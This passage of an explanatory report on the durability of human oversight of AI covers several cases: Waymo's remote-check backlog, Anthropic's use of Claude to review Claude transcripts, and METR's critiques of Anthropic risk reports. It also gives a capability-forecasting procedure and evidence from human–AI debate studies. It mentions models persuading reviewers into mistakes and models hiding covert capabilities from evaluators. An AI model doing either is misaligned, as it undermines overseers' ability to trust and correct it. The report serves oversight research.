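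Persuading an engineer to approve a dangerous change differs from asking a member of the public for a donation, because the engineer may have training, written rules and colleagues to consult. Still, an organization that relies on a reviewer's judgement should test whether a model can persuade that reviewer to make a mistake.

### Authority does not depend on a test score

People also have authority over AI systems, which is a different kind of advantage because it doesn't depend on how well the systems score on benchmarks. A manager can refuse to use a system, a regulator can ban it, and a court can punish the people responsible for it.

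California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. To do so, it needed the legal power to act and reliable information about what the cars had done. It did not have to show that its officials drove better than the cars, which most people don't, according to Waymo's figures.

Officials still need ability to use their authority well. Those who can't understand the evidence, or who see only what a company chooses to show them, may keep their power but approve whatever they are given. Accountability also helps only if someone can find out afterwards what went wrong.

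### The San Francisco power cut

A human advantage also has to be available where it is needed. On December 20, 2025, a power cut began in San Francisco in the late morning and had spread to large parts of the city by nightfall. Drivers there must treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. Brooks notes that people who don't know the rule tend to do this anyway.

Waymo had designed its cars to do the same, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions and added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over.

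The remote workers had no trouble recognising a dark traffic light. There were simply too few of them at the moment the requests arrived. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens:

1. Ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute.
2. On a normal day, five cars a minute ask for help, and hardly anyone waits.
3. During a power cut, 25 cars a minute ask, so the queue grows by five cars a minute.
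4. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait 150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes, possibly with traffic stuck behind it.

The average load would have been a poor guide to how many workers such a day required, because a power cut leaves many cars needing help at once. If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over eight hours, there would have been about 15 a minute, and eight workers could have checked them all at 30 seconds each.

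Waymo responded by reducing the need for human checks. It said it had introduced them out of caution in its early days, and that a software update would let cars drive "more decisively" in a power cut. Brooks compares the checks to a debugging feature that the company should have made unnecessary before it put so many cars on the road. The update may well be an improvement, because the rule for traffic lights that have lost power is simple. But any company will be tempted to reduce human checks when they slow down a system that usually works.

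Checking what AI models have done raises the same problem on a larger scale. After Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them. At five minutes each, reading those would have taken more than 400 people a year of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Using Claude was probably the only practical way to check so many transcripts, but it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

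### When safety rests on what a model cannot do

Companies can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause a disaster, because it is not inclined to, or because safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combined all three arguments and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low.

METR's reviewers agreed with that verdict as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on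 the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

Arguments that AI models pose little risk because they lack the ability to do harm had been getting weaker for a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found a low risk of sabotage, partly because Claude Opus 4 was not very capable. By early 2026, models were scoring too high on Anthropic's tests of automated research for the tests to show what the models could not do. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this inadequate.

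Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

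"This model can't do it" is a much safer claim than most of those that sceptics have made since 1960, because Anthropic can test the model it has, whereas Bar-Hillel had to reason about machines nobody had built. The claim becomes riskier when people extend it to the next model. Five of the six recorded claims about the limits of learning systems have proved wrong, three of them within three years. Several were disproved by methods the sceptics had considered and dismissed, so a model's failure to do something one way is weak evidence that it can't be done another way.

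Safety evaluators also face a problem that Bar-Hillel did not, because a model might hide what it can do. As part of its argument, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges in its list of limitations that they might, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

Repeating the assessment often is a partial remedy. METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that periodically reviewing a whole company is a more promising way to assess misalignment than reviewing each model when it goes on sale. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over several months, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. She also finds companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify, and wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind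 their conclusions so that outside scientists can judge it.

### A forecasting procedure

Anyone who relies on a human advantage should have some idea of how long it will last. The record suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. **Name the test.** Choose a task, a score and the conditions, including whether the machine may use tools.
2. **Take a base rate.** Find similar gaps between people and machines, and see how long they lasted. Count the gaps that are still open as well.
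3. **Check the trend.** Compare successive models on the same test.
4. **Look for routes around the ability.** Ask how a machine could do the job without the skill that people use.
5. **Separate a first success from reliable use.** Make a second forecast for when the machine will succeed often enough to matter.

Gaps on recent tests are more useful for setting the base rate than the survival estimate for the twenty recorded claims, because that estimate rests mostly on evidence from an earlier era.

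### How long will people judge a scene better?

One human advantage is judging what is going on in a picture or video, as a safety inspector might when looking at a camera feed. The test used here is Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools. People score 93.1%, and the best model in October 2026 scored 53.6%, a gap of about 40 points. For this forecast, the advantage has mostly gone when a model scores at least 83.1%, which is within ten points of people.

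Five earlier tests had gaps of more than 30 points.

| Test | First gap | Later gap | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd contest, 2016 | 33 points | About 1, on a similar set | 3 years |
| SimpleBench, 2024 | 42 points | 7 | About a year |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 57 points | None | 18 months at most |
| IntPhys 2, 2025 | 39 points | About 28, by an easier method | Still open after about 18 months |
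| BabyVision, 2026 | 44 points | 4, with Python | 6 months |

Machines came within ten points on four of the five. If the new gap lasts as long as one of those four did, it will close between April 2027 and autumn 2029. It could last longer, as IntPhys 2 shows.

The trend suggests an earlier date. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.5% on this test, the best of the models that led the field in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 19 points more. If that improvement took three to six months, the best score rose by 3.2 to 6.4 points a month. At that rate, a model would gain the 29.5 points still needed to reach 83.1% in five to nine months, between March and July 2027. Progress often slows near the top of a test, so the real date is likely to be later.

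BabyVision shows that the first three steps can miss the effect of tools. In January 2026, a forecaster who looked at its 44-point gap and at the earlier tests would probably have guessed that the gap would take one to three years to close. Models that could run Python nearly closed it in six months. Tools have not closed the gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense so far, but a machine in the real world has other options. For example, a car with a laser scanner can measure a parking space instead of judging its width by eye.

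Taken together, these put the chance that a model reaches 83.1% without tools at roughly 30% by the middle of 2027, 60% by the end of 2027, and 85% by the end of 2029. These figures are this report's own judgements and were not calculated with a formula.

Models will do long tasks reliably later than they first manage them half the time. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, quotes its figures for GPT-5. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 25 minutes, about a fifth as long. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote for METR (2026) that the lengths had grown about sixfold in nine months. If the 80% figure grows as fast, it will take about eight and a half months to reach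 the length that models now manage half the time.

The same author warns that people overstate the precision of these measurements, and nobody has shown that the delay is similar for vision. An inspector with 80% accuracy also misjudges 200 scenes in every thousand. A model that passes the test at the end of 2027 might therefore become a dependable inspector in late 2028 at the earliest, and probably later where mistakes are dangerous.

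Several results would show that the forecast is wrong:

- A model reaches 83.1% before March 2027, which would make the forecast too slow.
- The best score is still below 70% at the end of 2027, which would make it too fast.
- Models pass the published questions but do much worse on new ones of the same kind, which would mean that the score no longer measures the ability.
- Depth mistakes stay as common through two more generations of models, which would suggest that this part of seeing needs a different method.

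### The case that oversight will last longer

Test scores may give too bleak a picture. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody needs to predict breakthroughs, because new technology takes so long to spread. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo started testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. That gave governments plenty of time to prepare, although Narayanan complains that they wasted it.

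This argument works well for hospitals, factories and roads, but it is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else has it. There may be little delay at all in these companies, where a failure of oversight could do the most damage. METR found that AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside them in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's list of worrying developments, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

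AI's unreliability is a better reason to expect human checks to last. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, which leaves a lot of failures for someone to find. Customers harmed by those failures have a good reason to keep people in charge. But mistakes become harder to find as they become rarer, and a reviewer who has approved 500 good results in a row may not look carefully at the next one.

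People can also use AI tools to check AI output. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted passages in support. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Training the models to be more persuasive made it easier for people to find the truth, so persuasion is less of a threat when another model argues the other side. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many programming errors as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

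*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI, but usually made the result worse when the AI was better, often because people did not know when to trust it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, doctors who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored about 90%.

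These experiments measured average accuracy, but an overseer's main job is to catch the rare result that would be disastrous. A person who slightly lowers the average might still be worth having if they catch such results. But the pattern gives reason to doubt that just adding a human reviewer will keep working as models improve.

The most helpful tools seem to be those that turn a hard judgement into an easier one. Khan's judges could weigh a quotation without reading the whole story. Nobody could check the computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it, which would take 201 days nonstop at one line a second. Mathematicians instead rely on checking programs that apply rules people wrote. No such rules exist yet for deciding whether a research plan is sensible or a model's account of its own work is honest, so people still have to judge those themselves.
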